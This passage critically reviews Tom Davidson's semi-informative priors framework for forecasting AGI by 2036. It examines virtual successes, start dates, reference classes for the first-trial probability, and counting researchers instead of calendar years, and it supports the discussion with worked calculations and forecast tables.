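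Each value of *v* implies a starting belief about *p*. With *v* = 0.1 and a starting estimate of 1/100, the average of *p* is 1/100 but the median is about 1/16,000. Someone with this belief thinks AGI is probably almost unattainable, with a small chance that it is easy. Fifty failures make the easy case much less likely, so the large drop in their estimate is consistent with what they believed. The problem is the starting belief, because nothing the recluse knows suggests that AGI must be either very easy or extremely hard.

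With *v* = 10, by contrast, the forecaster is 90% sure that *p* lies between roughly 1/180 and 1/65. That is very precise for a guess based on comparisons with other projects, though it might be right for a project with many close precedents that had all proved about equally difficult. Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the report, suggested that *v* should be lower the more the reference classes differ from one another and the more the members within each class differ. The 90% range runs from roughly 1/1,900 to 1/34 with *v* = 1, and from roughly 1/25,000 to 1/26 with *v* = 0.5. Either value of *v* seems defensible for a technology with no close precedent, and this supports Davidson's range better than his reaction to the table does.

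His argument from the shape of the curve is weaker, and he gives it only a little weight. He thinks *p* is more likely to lie between 0 and 1/10,000 than between 1/10,000 and 2/10,000, which requires *v* to be at most 1. *Rethinking Laplace’s Rule of Succession* makes a similar case for putting extra belief on very small probabilities. But with *v* = 1 and a starting estimate of 1/100, the lower interval is only about 1% more likely than the upper one. Anyone who strongly favors the lower interval should prefer *v* = 0.5, which makes that interval about 2.4 times as likely as the upper one. Favoring small probabilities also sets no lower limit on *v*. Taken far enough, it leads to *v* = 0 and the 1/λ prior, under which AGI never arrives and which Sevilla and Erdil had to repair.

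Using exactly one virtual success also has a practical advantage. A starting estimate of 1/*N* then means even odds of success within *N* − 1 years, which is easy to check against intuition. With *v* = 0.5, the chance of success within *N* years is about 42%. Davidson offers this argument only as a possible tiebreaker.

The choice has a modest effect on the forecast for 2036:

| Starting estimate | *v* = 0.1 | *v* = 0.5 | *v* = 1 | *v* = 2 | *v* = 10 |
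|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 2.0% | 6.4% | 8.9% | 11% | 14% |
| 1/300 | 1.6% | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.7% | 5.1% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.6% |

High values of *v* make little difference to the forecast because the drop caused by failure is already small and can only shrink towards zero. Lower values, however, can keep halving the forecast without limit. The forecast therefore depends far more on whether 0.1 is a reasonable value than on whether 10 is.

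Davidson adds that the table may exaggerate the effect of lowering *v* from 1 to 0.5. Forecasters often choose *N* to match a belief about a long period, such as a 50% chance of AGI within 100 years. With *v* = 1, that belief gives a starting estimate of about 1/100. With *v* = 0.5, he says, it gives something closer to 1/50, and the forecast drops only from 8.9% to 8.0%. But 1/50 is slightly too high, since it gives AGI a 56% chance in the first century. Matching the 50% exactly takes a starting estimate of about 1/68, which gives a forecast of 7.3%. This adjustment removes over a third of the difference shown in the table.

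The choice of *v*, the number of virtual successes, matters more over longer periods. With a starting estimate of 1/100, reducing *v* from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of AGI by 2100 from 33% to 23%. The far tail changes most. Someone who started at 1/300 in 1956 would have given about a 3% chance that AGI would take more than 10,000 years with *v* = 1, and about 12% with *v* = 0.5. Davidson has no strong intuitions about such remote outcomes and finds both figures broadly acceptable.

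### Other start dates

The start date affects the forecast only through the number of failures, so an earlier start adds failures and lowers the forecast. Davidson tries five start dates, all with one virtual success: 5000 BC, 1650, 1945, 1956 and 2000. He includes 1650 because that is roughly when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols. For 5000 BC, he imagines someone arguing that people have always tried to automate their work and that AGI would merely complete that effort.

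The forecasts for 2036 are:

| Start date | Failures by the end of 2020 | Starting estimate 1/50 | Starting estimate 1/100 | Starting estimate 1/300 | Starting estimate 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 20 | 19% | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | 64 | 12% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 1945 | 75 | 11% | 8.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 1650 | 370 | 3.7% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 5000 BC | about 7,000 | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |

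Moving the start year between 1945 and 2000 makes no visible difference if the starting estimate is 1/1000, because 20 failures and 75 failures are both few compared with 1,000. It matters a good deal if the starting estimate is 1/50. The highest forecasts therefore combine an optimistic starting estimate with a late start year, which leaves few failures to correct the optimism. The year 2000 is also harder to justify than 1956 under the method's restrictions, because it relies on an estimate of the brain's computing power, an amount that $1 billion could first buy at about that time.

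The last row looks like a strong argument for scepticism. If the count begins in 5000 BC, there have been so many failures (about 7,000) that the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 0.2% for every starting estimate in the table.

### What an ancient year is worth

That conclusion assumes that a year in the Bronze Age had the same chance of producing AGI as 2020. This assumption is disputable even for the years since 1956, and Epoch AI remarks that the problem is especially noticeable with very early start dates. Technology advanced far more slowly in antiquity by every measure Davidson knows of, so an ancient year without AGI is much weaker evidence than a recent one.

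His solution is to count each year in proportion to how much was going on in it. He tries three measures:

- the number of people alive that year, on the idea that twice as many people should make twice as much progress;
- the percentage growth of the world economy;
- the percentage growth of French GDP per person, as a stand-in for technological progress in leading countries.

France has usable records and was reasonably close to the technological frontier in both Roman and modern times. For each measure, he scales the weights so that the average year between 1956 and 2020 counts as one trial, so the years since 1956 still add up to 64 trials. He then adds up the weights of all the years from 5000 BC to 1956.

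Nearly 7,000 calendar years shrink to 168 trials when weighted by population, 220 by economic growth and 139 by technological progress. On the last measure, an average year before 1956 counts for about a fiftieth of a modern one. The forecasts for 2036 recover accordingly:

| Weighting of years before 1956 | Starting estimate 1/2 | Starting estimate 1/100 | Starting estimate 1/300 | Starting estimate 1/1000 |
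|---|---|---|---|---|
| By technological progress | 7.3% | 5.0% | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| By population | 6.4% | 4.6% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| By economic growth | 5.3% | 4.0% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| Not counted at all | 20% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |

None of the measures is very good. Population is the easiest to estimate but the least closely tied to technology. French income per person is in principle the most closely tied, but Davidson expects it to understate ancient progress because better farming in antiquity often increased the population rather than incomes, so the figure of 139 trials is probably too low. Still, the three measures are very different and all give between 100 and 300 trials, which is reassuring. In that range, even Laplace's rule, with its absurd starting estimate, gives between 5% and 7%. Using half a virtual success gives the early failures more weight and lowers the forecasts to between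 1% and 5%.

Choosing an earlier start date is equivalent to choosing a lower starting estimate. Suppose one person starts in 5000 BC at 1/100 and counts 139 failures before 1956, while another starts in 1956 at 1/239. From 1956 on, the two have identical beliefs about *p* and update them identically after each failure. The notes in Open Philanthropy's edition give a general formula for this conversion, but it multiplies the early failures by *v* where the update rule divides by it. The error makes no difference when *v* is 1. When *v* is 0.5, the 139 failures lower 1/100 to 1/378, not to the 1/170 that the printed formula gives.

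This equivalence can also lead a forecaster to count the same evidence twice. A forecaster who chose 1/300 based on the state of the world in 1956 presumably knew that no earlier century had produced a thinking machine. Adding another 139 failures would lower the probability of AGI again for evidence the estimate already included. The early years should be counted only if the starting estimate ignores them.

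Davidson slightly widens his range for the probability of AGI by 2036, from 1.5–9% to 1–10%, to allow for other start dates and for half a virtual success. He keeps his central estimate at about 4%. The forecast in the central case is 4.2%, which falls to 3.6% if the number of virtual successes, *v*, is 0.5 instead of 1, and rises to 4.8% if the start date moves to 2000. Changing the starting estimate from 1/1000 to 1/100 raises the forecast from 1.5% to 8.9%.

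## How reference classes set the starting estimate

Davidson sets the first-trial probability by comparing AGI with other things people have tried to achieve, and Epoch AI considers the choice of comparisons one of the most important parts of the method. Davidson calls his arguments on this point fairly weak. He put his effort into the framework rather than gathering data, and he thinks a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three in either direction, perhaps more.

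He first lists reference classes that might bear on how hard AGI is. He then derives an estimate or a limit from each class, using data where they exist and intuition otherwise. Finally, he weighs the results by how relevant each class seems.

He illustrates this with invented numbers, supposing that people solve a quarter of hard computer science problems within 20 years, that technologies with a comparable effect on automation appear less than once a century, and that scientific fields reach an ambitious goal within 50 years more than 5% of the time. These rates give a starting estimate of 1/61, a ceiling of 1/100 and a floor of about 1/950, respectively. Someone who sees AGI as a large collection of computer science problems rather than one would give the 1/61 little weight and settle on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100.

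### From a success rate to a starting estimate

The translation uses the update rule with one virtual success, which gives success within *T* years a probability of *T*/(*N* − 1 + *T*). If a share *q* of comparable projects succeed within *T* years, then

*N* = 1 + *T*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

A success rate of 25% within 100 years gives *N* = 1 + 100 × 0.75/0.25 = 301, or a starting estimate of about 1/300. A rate of 50% within 50 years gives *N* = 51, or about 1/50.

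The conversion also works in reverse, which helps because few people have intuitions about yearly chances of 1/300 or 1/1000:

| First-trial probability | Success within 30 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 77% | 85% | 92% |
| 1/50 | 38% | 51% | 67% |
| 1/100 | 23% | 34% | 50% |
| 1/300 | 9% | 14% | 25% |
| 1/1000 | 3% | 5% | 9% |
| 1/3000 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
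| 1/10,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

### Ambitious technologies that a field is trying to build

The class that Davidson considers most relevant consists of ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. Ideally he would have counted how often such efforts succeed. Instead, in the supplement *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, he lists some of the great successes of science and engineering:

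| Achievement | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The atom bomb, starting before anyone knew of the strong nuclear force | 1930 | 1945 | 15 |
| An account of how DNA, RNA and proteins are related | 1927 | 1957 | 30 |
| Most of the classes of antibiotic now in use | 1900 | 1962 | 62 |
| The moon landing and the jumbo jet, starting before powered flight | 1900 | 1969 | 69 |
| Three billion internet users, starting from the first general-purpose digital computer | 1945 | 2015 | 70 |
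| The standard model of particle physics | 1895 | 1970 | 75 |
| The electrification of the United States and Britain | 1880 | 1960 | 80 |
| The periodic table, starting from Lavoisier's list of elements | 1789 | 1871 | 82 |
| Fast reading, writing and editing of DNA | 1927 | 2020 | 93 |
| Solar panels supplying 2.6% of the world's electricity, starting from the first panel | 1881 | 2017 | 136 |
| Steam engines supplying 80% of power in the United States, starting from the first commercial engine | 1712 | 1860 | 148 |

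Counting the two DNA achievements separately gives eleven cases. Their median is 75 years and their mean is 78, which match Davidson's figures.

He draws three numbers from this record. The lowest is a floor for the starting estimate, which he argues should be above 1/3000 and probably above 1/1000. He thinks giving a serious field less than a 3% chance of achieving one of its central aims in a century, or less than a 1% chance in 30 years, would be overconfident. The highest is an optimistic estimate of 1/50, for people who think AGI resembles the quicker items on the list. Taking the list at face value would give between 1/100 and 1/50, since a median wait of 75 years corresponds to 1/76.

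His cautious estimate is 1/300. AGI may be more ambitious than anything on the list. It may also arrive as thousands of specialised programs, and extending them to cover every human task could take more than a century. Research may also succeed more often when scientists explore freely than when they pursue a fixed goal, in which case AI research might produce something transformative that isn't AGI.

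The list doesn't fit the class very well. Nobody in 1895 was trying to build the standard model, and the periodic table isn't a technology. Four of the entries (the internet, electrification, solar power and steam) measure how long an existing invention took to spread, whereas AGI, on Davidson's definition, only needs to exist at a competitive price. But these problems don't change the timing much. The median without those four entries is 69 years.

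The definition of "feasible" is a bigger problem for the recluse of 1956. The supplement counts a technology as feasible only if many experts think it possible eventually and a reasonable proportion think it possible within decades. The second condition brings in expert opinion about timing, which the method is supposed to exclude. The evidence that AI is a serious field also comes from long after 1956. It consists of some forty organisations working on AGI and the $483 million that the AI company DeepMind spent in 2018.

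### The missing failures

The main weakness of this reference class is that it includes only successes, because Davidson compiled the list by looking back at what had worked. He says that it leaves out many failed projects, and AGI could turn out to be more like those. He divides his cautious estimate by three to allow for this.

He gives two reasons for not lowering it further. First, researchers tend to abandon hopeless projects, so a long run of trials, each a year of sustained effort by a serious field, is a sign of promise. Second, most experts think AGI is feasible, partly because the human brain shows that general intelligence can exist, though he notes that it may be possible only in biological systems. The first reason is weaker, because alchemists persisted at a hopeless project for centuries.

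How far to cut the starting estimate depends on how many failures the list omits, which can be estimated roughly. A starting estimate of 1/300 implies a 25% success rate within a century. Nine of the eleven achievements took less than a century, so at that rate they would have to come from 36 projects. The list would then be missing 25 comparable projects that ran for a century without success, or more than two for every success it contains. A starting estimate of 1/1000 would require about 90 missing projects, and 1/3000 about 270.

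It seems quite possible that 25 serious scientific fields each spent a century on a central aim and failed, but it is much harder to believe that 270 did, given how few fields have existed for that long. So selection bias is a good reason to prefer 1/300 to 1/76, but a poor reason to go below 1/3000. To justify a figure that low, a sceptic has to argue that AGI is much harder than the other projects, not just that the list is incomplete.

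An unbiased list would start from what people hoped for or predicted, before anyone knew how it would turn out. Davidson suggests collecting predictions of seemingly crazy technologies from 1850 to 1920 and counting how many came true. He also suggests testing the whole method on what people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century. He leaves both for future research.

The later evidence on predicted technologies is anecdotal and mixed. *Timing Technology*, an essay on the lessons of the Media Lab, describes how visionaries there saw early on how transformative a pocket-sized computer would be. Smartphones did arrive, but only in the mid-2000s, and most of the success went to latecomers. The writer Vaclav Smil is harsher. In a passage from his book *Invention and Innovation* that Novel Investor reproduces, he judges that past forecasts of how inventions would shape the future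 show "only very limited success and a preponderance of failures".

Neither source provides a success rate that the formula could use, and they describe different errors. A forecast that comes true decades late is a reason for a lower starting estimate but still counts as a success over a century, whereas a technology that never arrives counts as a failure over any period.

### Technologies that people were seeking in 2020

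Scientists are trying to build other ambitious technologies besides AGI. If 1/50 is a fair starting estimate for AGI, it might also seem fair for other technologies with the same features, and together these estimates could imply an implausible number of revolutions in the next decade. Davidson therefore uses the technologies that scientific fields were seeking in 2020 to set an upper limit on the estimate for AGI.

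He supposes that ten technologies could transform society. He expects fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in ten years, so he concludes that the starting estimate should be below 1/100. If he expects fewer than 0.25, the limit drops to 1/300.

The arithmetic doesn't work as it stands. Ten technologies, each with a 1/100 chance per year, would produce about one success in ten years, not half of one. The exact figure under the update rule is slightly lower, because each failure reduces the estimate:

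10 × 10/(99 + 10) ≈ 0.92.

At 1/300 the expected number is 100/309, or 0.32, which is also above the stated limit of 0.25. On these assumptions alone, the ceilings should be 1/191 and 1/391. Supposing that the technologies tend to succeed or fail together wouldn't help, since correlation doesn't affect the expected number.

One way to close the gap is to assume that people had already been seeking these technologies for a long time. If each had *n* years of failure behind it by 2020, the expected number of successes in the next ten years is

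100 / (*N* + *n* + 9).

With *n* = 91, this is exactly 0.5 for a starting estimate of 1/100 and exactly 0.25 for 1/300. So the single assumption of about 90 years of earlier effort produces both of Davidson's ceilings. Ninety years seems long for an average, but a shorter history still closes most of the gap. If all ten had been pursued for 64 years, as AGI has, the expected numbers would be 0.58 and 0.27.

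The other way is to assume that some of the technologies would not be transformative. For 1/100 to meet the limit of 0.5, the transformative share could be at most just over half if there was no earlier effort, and at most 86% if there were 64 years of it. Some combination of the two assumptions is plausible, and if we accept it, we can keep the ceiling of 1/100.

The argument still rests on uncertain assumptions. The expected number of successes depends on how many technologies are on the list, and someone with looser criteria could easily find more than ten. The limits of 0.5 and 0.25 are guesses. AGI might also be easier or harder than the average technology on the list, in which case a ceiling on the average is weak evidence about AGI. Davidson thinks this class is highly relevant in principle, because a method that makes unrealistic predictions about other technologies shouldn't be trusted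 for AGI, but he has very little confidence in the precise numbers.

### Developments that transformed work and society

A common objection to AGI is that its effects would be too large to be realistic. Davidson quantifies this objection by asking how often developments with such large effects have occurred. AGI is only one possible development of this kind, so the chance of AGI in a given year must be lower than the chance that at least one transformative development occurs that year.

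He assumes that there have been two transformations, the Industrial Revolution and, presumably, the beginning of farming. Two events in, say, 12,000 calendar years would be a rate of 1/6000 per year. But he weights each year by its technological progress, as he does for early start dates. This gives a ceiling of 1/130, or two transformations in about 260 years of progress at the modern pace.

The estimated rate also depends on when the count starts. From 5000 BC to 2020, weighting by technological progress gives 203 trials, 139 of them before 1956. Farming was already well established by 5000 BC, so only the Industrial Revolution falls in that period, and the rate is 1/203. Counting both farming and the Industrial Revolution would make it about 1/100. A class with two members can't support much more precision than this, and Davidson allows that there may have been no past developments comparable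 to AGI.

The rarity of transformations is a fairly mild objection to AGI. A starting estimate of 1/130 gives AGI a 44% chance within a century of effort. After 64 failures, it still gives a 7.7% chance by the end of 2036.

But 1/130 is only an upper limit, and a sceptic can argue for a lower figure because something other than AGI might cause the next transformation. If the same ten technologies that people were seeking in 2020 share the 1/130 equally, each has a yearly chance of 1/1300, and the forecast for AGI by 2036 falls to 1.2%. A rate of 1/130 a year is also about 0.08 transformations per decade, far below the 0.5 that Davidson is willing to accept when he considers those ten technologies. He probably uses a lower standard of impact there, since he also calls them "high impact" technologies.

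Whether an equal share is fair depends on how AGI compares with the other nine. AGI would affect every kind of intellectual work at once. Someone who thinks this makes it unusually likely to be transformative will give it much more than a tenth, while someone who thinks this makes it unusually hard to develop will give it less. Davidson thinks a technology's impact is relevant to its difficulty, and he finds this class somewhat informative.

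### Mathematical conjectures

Of the reference classes, mathematical conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI least. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a page published by the research group AI Impacts in 2020, Bergal estimated how long notable conjectures remain open. In 2014, the group collected conjectures that Wikipedia mentioned and recorded when mathematicians had posed and resolved them. In 2020, it rechecked the list and marked those whose status had changed.

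A list of this kind includes conjectures that are still open, and leaving them out would make the average wait look too short. The group used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard statistical method that also takes account of how long the unsolved cases have lasted so far. The share of conjectures still open closely follows an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, so about half remain open after 117 years and a quarter after 234. The yearly chance of a resolution is therefore

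ln 2 / 117 ≈ 1/170.

Bergal lists several biases. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make the rate too high. Conjectures may also become famous because they resist proof, which would make the rate too low for conjectures in general. The data also include few very old conjectures.

On an exponential curve, a conjecture that has been open for 200 years is as likely to be resolved next year as one posed last week, so past failures don't change the estimate. If conjectures varied widely in difficulty, the easy ones would be resolved first, and the yearly chance for the rest would decline with age, much as the update rule predicts for AGI. Either these conjectures don't differ much in difficulty, or the growing number of mathematicians has made up for the difference. Someone who took both the rate and the shape from this class would ignore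 the 64 failures and give AGI a 9.0% chance by 2036. Updating on those failures from a starting estimate of 1/170, with the usual single virtual success, gives 6.4%.

The rate also depends on who is working on the problems. AI systems resolved many open mathematical problems in 2026. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AI models, with varying degrees of autonomy, solved more than half of the research problems in a test called First Proof. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* recounts how an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture, posed by Paul Erdős in 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The 1/170 yearly rate comes from a period when people worked largely unaided. A yearly base rate is a good guide only while the effort per year stays similar.

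Davidson doubts that proving a conjecture is much like developing AGI, and he gives this class the least weight.

### Weighing the results

Side by side, with one virtual success and a start in 1956, the four classes give:

| Reference class | Starting estimate | Chance of AGI within 100 years | Chance by the end of 2036, after 64 failures | Relevance to AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies that a field is trying to build: floor | above 1/3000 | above 3.2% | above 0.5% | highest |
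| The same class: cautious estimate | 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% | highest |
| The same class: optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 67% | 12% | highest |
| Transformative developments | below 1/130 | below 44% | below 7.7% | moderate |
| Technologies sought in 2020: looser ceiling | below 1/100 | below 50% | below 8.9% | weak |
| The same class: stricter ceiling | below 1/300 | below 25% | below 4.2% | weak |
| Mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 37% | 6.4% | lowest |

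The last column is Davidson's own ranking. He found no precise formula useful for combining the results, so he used his judgment to choose a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, and he prefers the higher end. If he had to choose one number, it would be about 1/300, "perhaps higher". He thinks anything below 1/3000 or above 1/50 would be difficult to justify.

His central estimate of 1/300 is lower than the geometric mean of his three point estimates (1/50, 1/170 and 1/300), which is about 1/137 and would give AGI a 7.4% chance by 2036. He chooses 1/300 because he trusts his cautious reading of past technologies more than his optimistic one. The two readings differ mainly in how much they allow for missing failures and for how ambitious a goal AGI is. A reader who accepts the method but disagrees with the 4% most likely disagrees about the size of these allowances.

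### Picking the classes

Anyone can raise or lower the forecast by choosing different reference classes. A case belongs to many classes, and no rule determines which one is right. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Davidson says he tried to include classes that could raise the estimate as well as ones that could lower it. He also says he chose these four because he could get a somewhat meaningful number out of each, not because they were the most relevant. A relevant class that is hard to measure would therefore be missing.

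His reviewers proposed several other reference classes. One was "crazy-hard ancient ambitions", such as immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. Others were hard business problems and the number of years from a technology's inception to its realisation.

The ancient ambitions are the least favorable comparison for AGI. Of the six examples, people have achieved only the flight to the moon. If we assume that people pursued all six from 5000 BC, and weight the years by technological progress as before, the five failures account for 203 trials each and the moon flight for 152 up to 1969. The total is one success in 1,167 trials. A starting estimate of about 1/1200 gives AGI a 1.3% chance by the end of 2036, just below the bottom of the range Davidson first derived from his four classes.

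The starting estimate depends mostly on the assumption that people pursued these aims all along. Ancient storytellers imagined flying to the moon, but no scientific field attempted it until the twentieth century, and then it took decades. If we start counting when a field takes up each aim, the moon flight becomes a quick success and most of the other aims have hardly any record. Artificial minds also have a long history in legend. The disagreement is about whether AGI in 1956 was more like the moon flight in 1900, shortly before a field took it up, or in 5000 BC, thousands of years before.

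At the other extreme, taking the list of eleven successes at face value gives a starting estimate of 1/76 and a forecast of 10%. The choice of class can therefore change the forecast about eightfold, but this range excludes both near certainty and chances as low as one in a thousand.

AGI may not belong to any of these classes. No past invention could do all of people's intellectual work, so any comparison leaves out the feature that makes AGI unusual. Davidson answers that several different arguments can together narrow the range of reasonable starting estimates, even if each is weak on its own.

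Using several arguments helps only to the extent that they fail independently, and these were made by the same author at the same time. Anyone choosing reference classes in 2021 knew that AGI had not arrived. If that knowledge lowered the starting estimate, the update rule counted the same failures a second time, and the forecast is too low. The objection that no past case resembles AGI doesn't justify confidence that AGI is far away, because past cases then can't show that it would take thousands of years either.

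### Messiahs and philosopher's stones

Davidson argues that the method can give some unprecedented events a chance of several percent without giving the same chance to all of them. The coming of the Messiah by 2036 or the discovery of the philosopher's stone would get very different inputs from AGI. AGI gets a moderate starting estimate because it is a central aim of a serious scientific field, and no such field is looking for the philosopher's stone.

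The other inputs would change too. People have tried to turn lead into gold for a long time, so the count of failures for that event should start much earlier. Experts mostly think AGI is possible, but their doubts about the other events would justify a higher initial probability that those events can never happen. The effort going into AI is growing quickly, while few people now work on alchemy. If an event would give plenty of warning, as a colony on Mars would, a forecaster should predict its first clear signs instead of the event itself.

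This deals with magic and miracles, but not with technologies that closely resemble AGI in the relevant respects. If a scientific field were openly trying to halt ageing or read minds, and a reasonable number of experts thought it could be done, that technology would deserve roughly the same starting estimate as AGI, and Davidson's method would give it one. Whether the result is absurd depends on how many such technologies there are. Ten new projects that each start at 1/300 a year would yield an expected 0.3 successes in a decade, which is hard to call absurd. A hundred would yield about three, and three transformative technologies in ten years would be unprecedented.

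So the charge of absurdity depends on the same uncertain count as the ceiling from technologies sought in 2020. From that exercise, Davidson concluded that starting estimates above 1/100 might lead to implausible predictions elsewhere, but he found no good argument that lower estimates would.

### How much the definition of AGI matters

A large change in the goal changes the starting estimate because different reference classes become relevant. Transformative developments would be the wrong comparison for a chess program of grandmaster strength, so the ceiling of 1/130 would no longer apply. For a superintelligence, the class that favours success most, feasible technologies that scientists were trying to build, would be less relevant, so the estimate would depend on it less.

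Small changes to the definition of AGI do not affect the starting estimate. If AGI could cost twice as much as a human worker instead of the same amount, it would be easier to build, but the eleven past achievements, the two transformations, the half-life of conjectures and Davidson's judgments based on them would stay the same. This fault is tolerable when the starting estimate is uncertain by a factor of ten. Raising the estimate from 1/300 to 1/200, for example, would lift the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.7%, but a forecaster could not use any of the four classes to determine whether doubling the permitted cost justifies that increase.

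## Counting researchers and computation instead of years

Only a handful of people worked on AI in 1957, while some 22,400 published research on it in 2019, but the calendar-year rule counts each of those years as one failed trial. Davidson's other two trials, a 1% rise in researcher-years and a 1% rise in computation, use the figures on effort that the recluse gets every year. His central forecast for 2036 rises from about 4% to 8% when he counts researchers and to 15% when he counts computation.

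### Percentages rather than fixed amounts

The obvious unit of research effort is a single researcher-year. Suppose each one has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, and the forecaster keeps one virtual success. If *M* researcher-years give even odds, the chance of AGI by the time the total reaches *R* is

*R* / (*M* + *R*).

This is 10% when *R* is *M*/9 and 90% when *R* is 9*M*. So 80% of the probability falls between two values that differ by a factor of 81. That range is too narrow for someone who can't say whether AGI needs ten thousand researcher-years or ten billion.

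The range is also narrow in time. If the total grows by 11% a year, the chance of AGI climbs from 25% to 75% in 21 years. The recluse would have to pick a particular generation in advance, with no reason for choosing it. And if the total grew far beyond *M* without success, the chance of AGI in the next year would settle at about 10%, because growing effort would exactly offset the falling estimate of *p*. Davidson finds it unreasonable for a forecaster to stay equally hopeful about the next year after a thousand or even a million years of failure.

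Counting each 1% increase as one trial avoids both problems. Going from 100 researcher-years to 101 is one trial, and so is going from 1,000,000 to 1,010,000. When the total grows by a constant percentage each year, every year contains the same number of trials, so the new unit is a natural extension of the calendar year.

He also considered a compromise in which the number of trials in a year depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers working that year. This allows for diminishing returns to adding researchers in the same year, but not to adding research in later years. He thought the results looked plausible but found no simple economic model behind them. His preferred unit also has a flaw. It ignores the benefit of spreading work over time, so a thousand researchers working for one year count the same as a hundred working for ten.

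### Jones's growth model

The case for percentages comes partly from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be the level of AI technology, *L* the number of researchers and δ a positive constant. Then

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L* × *A*^φ.

The exponent φ describes how past progress affects present research. Earlier discoveries make researchers more productive if φ is positive and make further discoveries harder if it is negative, perhaps because people find the easy ideas first.

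Davidson assumes that φ is below 1, and there is evidence for this. If φ were exactly 1, technology's percentage growth rate would be proportional to the number of researchers. But during the twentieth century, the number of researchers grew exponentially while that rate stayed roughly constant.

To solve the equation, divide both sides by *A*^φ and integrate over time. Adding up *L* over time gives *R*, the total researcher-years so far, so

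*A*^(1−φ) / (1 − φ) = δ*R*,

and therefore

*A* = *k* × *R*^*m*, where *m* = 1/(1 − φ) and *k* is a positive constant.

A 1% rise in *R* multiplies *A* by 1.01^*m*, whatever the value of *R*. If φ is 0.5, then *m* is 2, and 1% more research raises the level of technology by 2.01%.

The last step is to assume that each 1% rise in *A* has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, which implies the same for each 1% rise in *R*. This assumption rests on two judgments that growth statistics could not establish. The first is a belief that the necessary progress could be of almost any order of magnitude, and the second is an impression that successive 1% rises bring similar amounts of qualitative progress.

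One could instead give every equal absolute rise in *A* the same chance of producing AGI. Each successive 1% rise would then be more likely to produce AGI than the last, which Davidson doubts because impressive breakthroughs don't seem to become more frequent as technology advances. He adds that this alternative would make the single researcher-year the trial again, but that is true only if φ is zero. If φ were 0.5, the chance per researcher-year would grow in proportion to the total number of researcher-years so far.

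So economics supports a relation between percentage increases in research and percentage increases in technology, but the link to AGI has to rest on the forecaster's ignorance of how much technology AGI needs. A forecaster with good reason to think that AGI needed between ten and a hundred times the technology of 1956 should not use this trial.

### Growth of 11% against growth of 4.3%

The new trial needs its own starting estimate. Davidson converts his estimate of 1/300 a year instead of collecting data on how many researcher-years other ambitious projects took. He chose 1/300 while picturing a field growing at an ordinary rate, so he sets the new estimate to make both rules give the same forecast for such a field. The forecast is higher if the field grows faster and lower if it grows more slowly.

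For the ordinary rate he uses 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of researchers in the United States from 1930 to 2014. For AI he uses 11%. Each year of AI research then counts as 11/4.3, or about 2.6, ordinary years. The 64 failed years become 164, the 16 years to the end of 2036 become 41, and the usual formula gives

41 / (299 + 164 + 41) ≈ 8.1%.

His own figure is 7.9%, and most of the gap disappears if we compound the two growth rates instead of dividing one by the other. The number of future trials rises about 2.6 times, but the forecast less than doubles, partly because the number of past failures rises by the same factor. With only 64 failures, the forecast would have been 10%.

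Dividing every term by 2.56, the unrounded ratio, shows what has changed:

16 / (117 + 80) ≈ 8.1%.

This is the calendar-year formula with a median wait of 117 years instead of 299. As long as growth is steady, counting researchers amounts to raising the starting estimate from 1/300 to about 1/118. As before, the forecast stays below 16/80, or 20%, however fast AI research grows.

The forecasts for 2036 at other growth rates are:

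| Starting estimate and ordinary growth | AI grows 3% | 7% | 11% | 16% | 21% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100, ordinary growth 4.3% | 7.3% | 11% | 13% | 15% | 16% |
| 1/300, ordinary growth 4.3% | 3.2% | 6.0% | 7.9% | 9.7% | 11% |
| 1/1000, ordinary growth 4.3% | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 4.4% | 5.3% |
| 1/100, ordinary growth 8.6% | 4.5% | 8.0% | 10% | 12% | 13% |
| 1/300, ordinary growth 8.6% | 1.8% | 3.6% | 5.1% | 6.5% | 7.6% |
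| 1/1000, ordinary growth 8.6% | 0.55% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 2.5% | 3.1% |

Davidson's range of 2% to 15% comes from the first and third rows. The low end combines 1/1000 with growth of 7%, and the high end combines 1/100 with growth of 16%.

None of his sources for AI's growth counts researchers year by year. The 11% comes from the 2019 edition of the AI Index, an annual survey of the field, which shows peer-reviewed AI papers rising from 10,319 to 88,429 in twenty years. Attendance at the largest conferences grew by 21% a year between 2011 and 2018. OECD figures show AI publications growing by 9% a year from 1980 to 2019, but by only 3% a year in the last ten years of that period. If there were ten researchers in 1956, their number grew by 13% a year to reach the 22,400 who published in 2019, or by about 17% a year to reach the 200,000 estimated by the Chinese company Tencent. Publications and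 conference attendance can grow faster than the number of researchers, so 11% could be too high for researchers, although both headcounts give higher rates.

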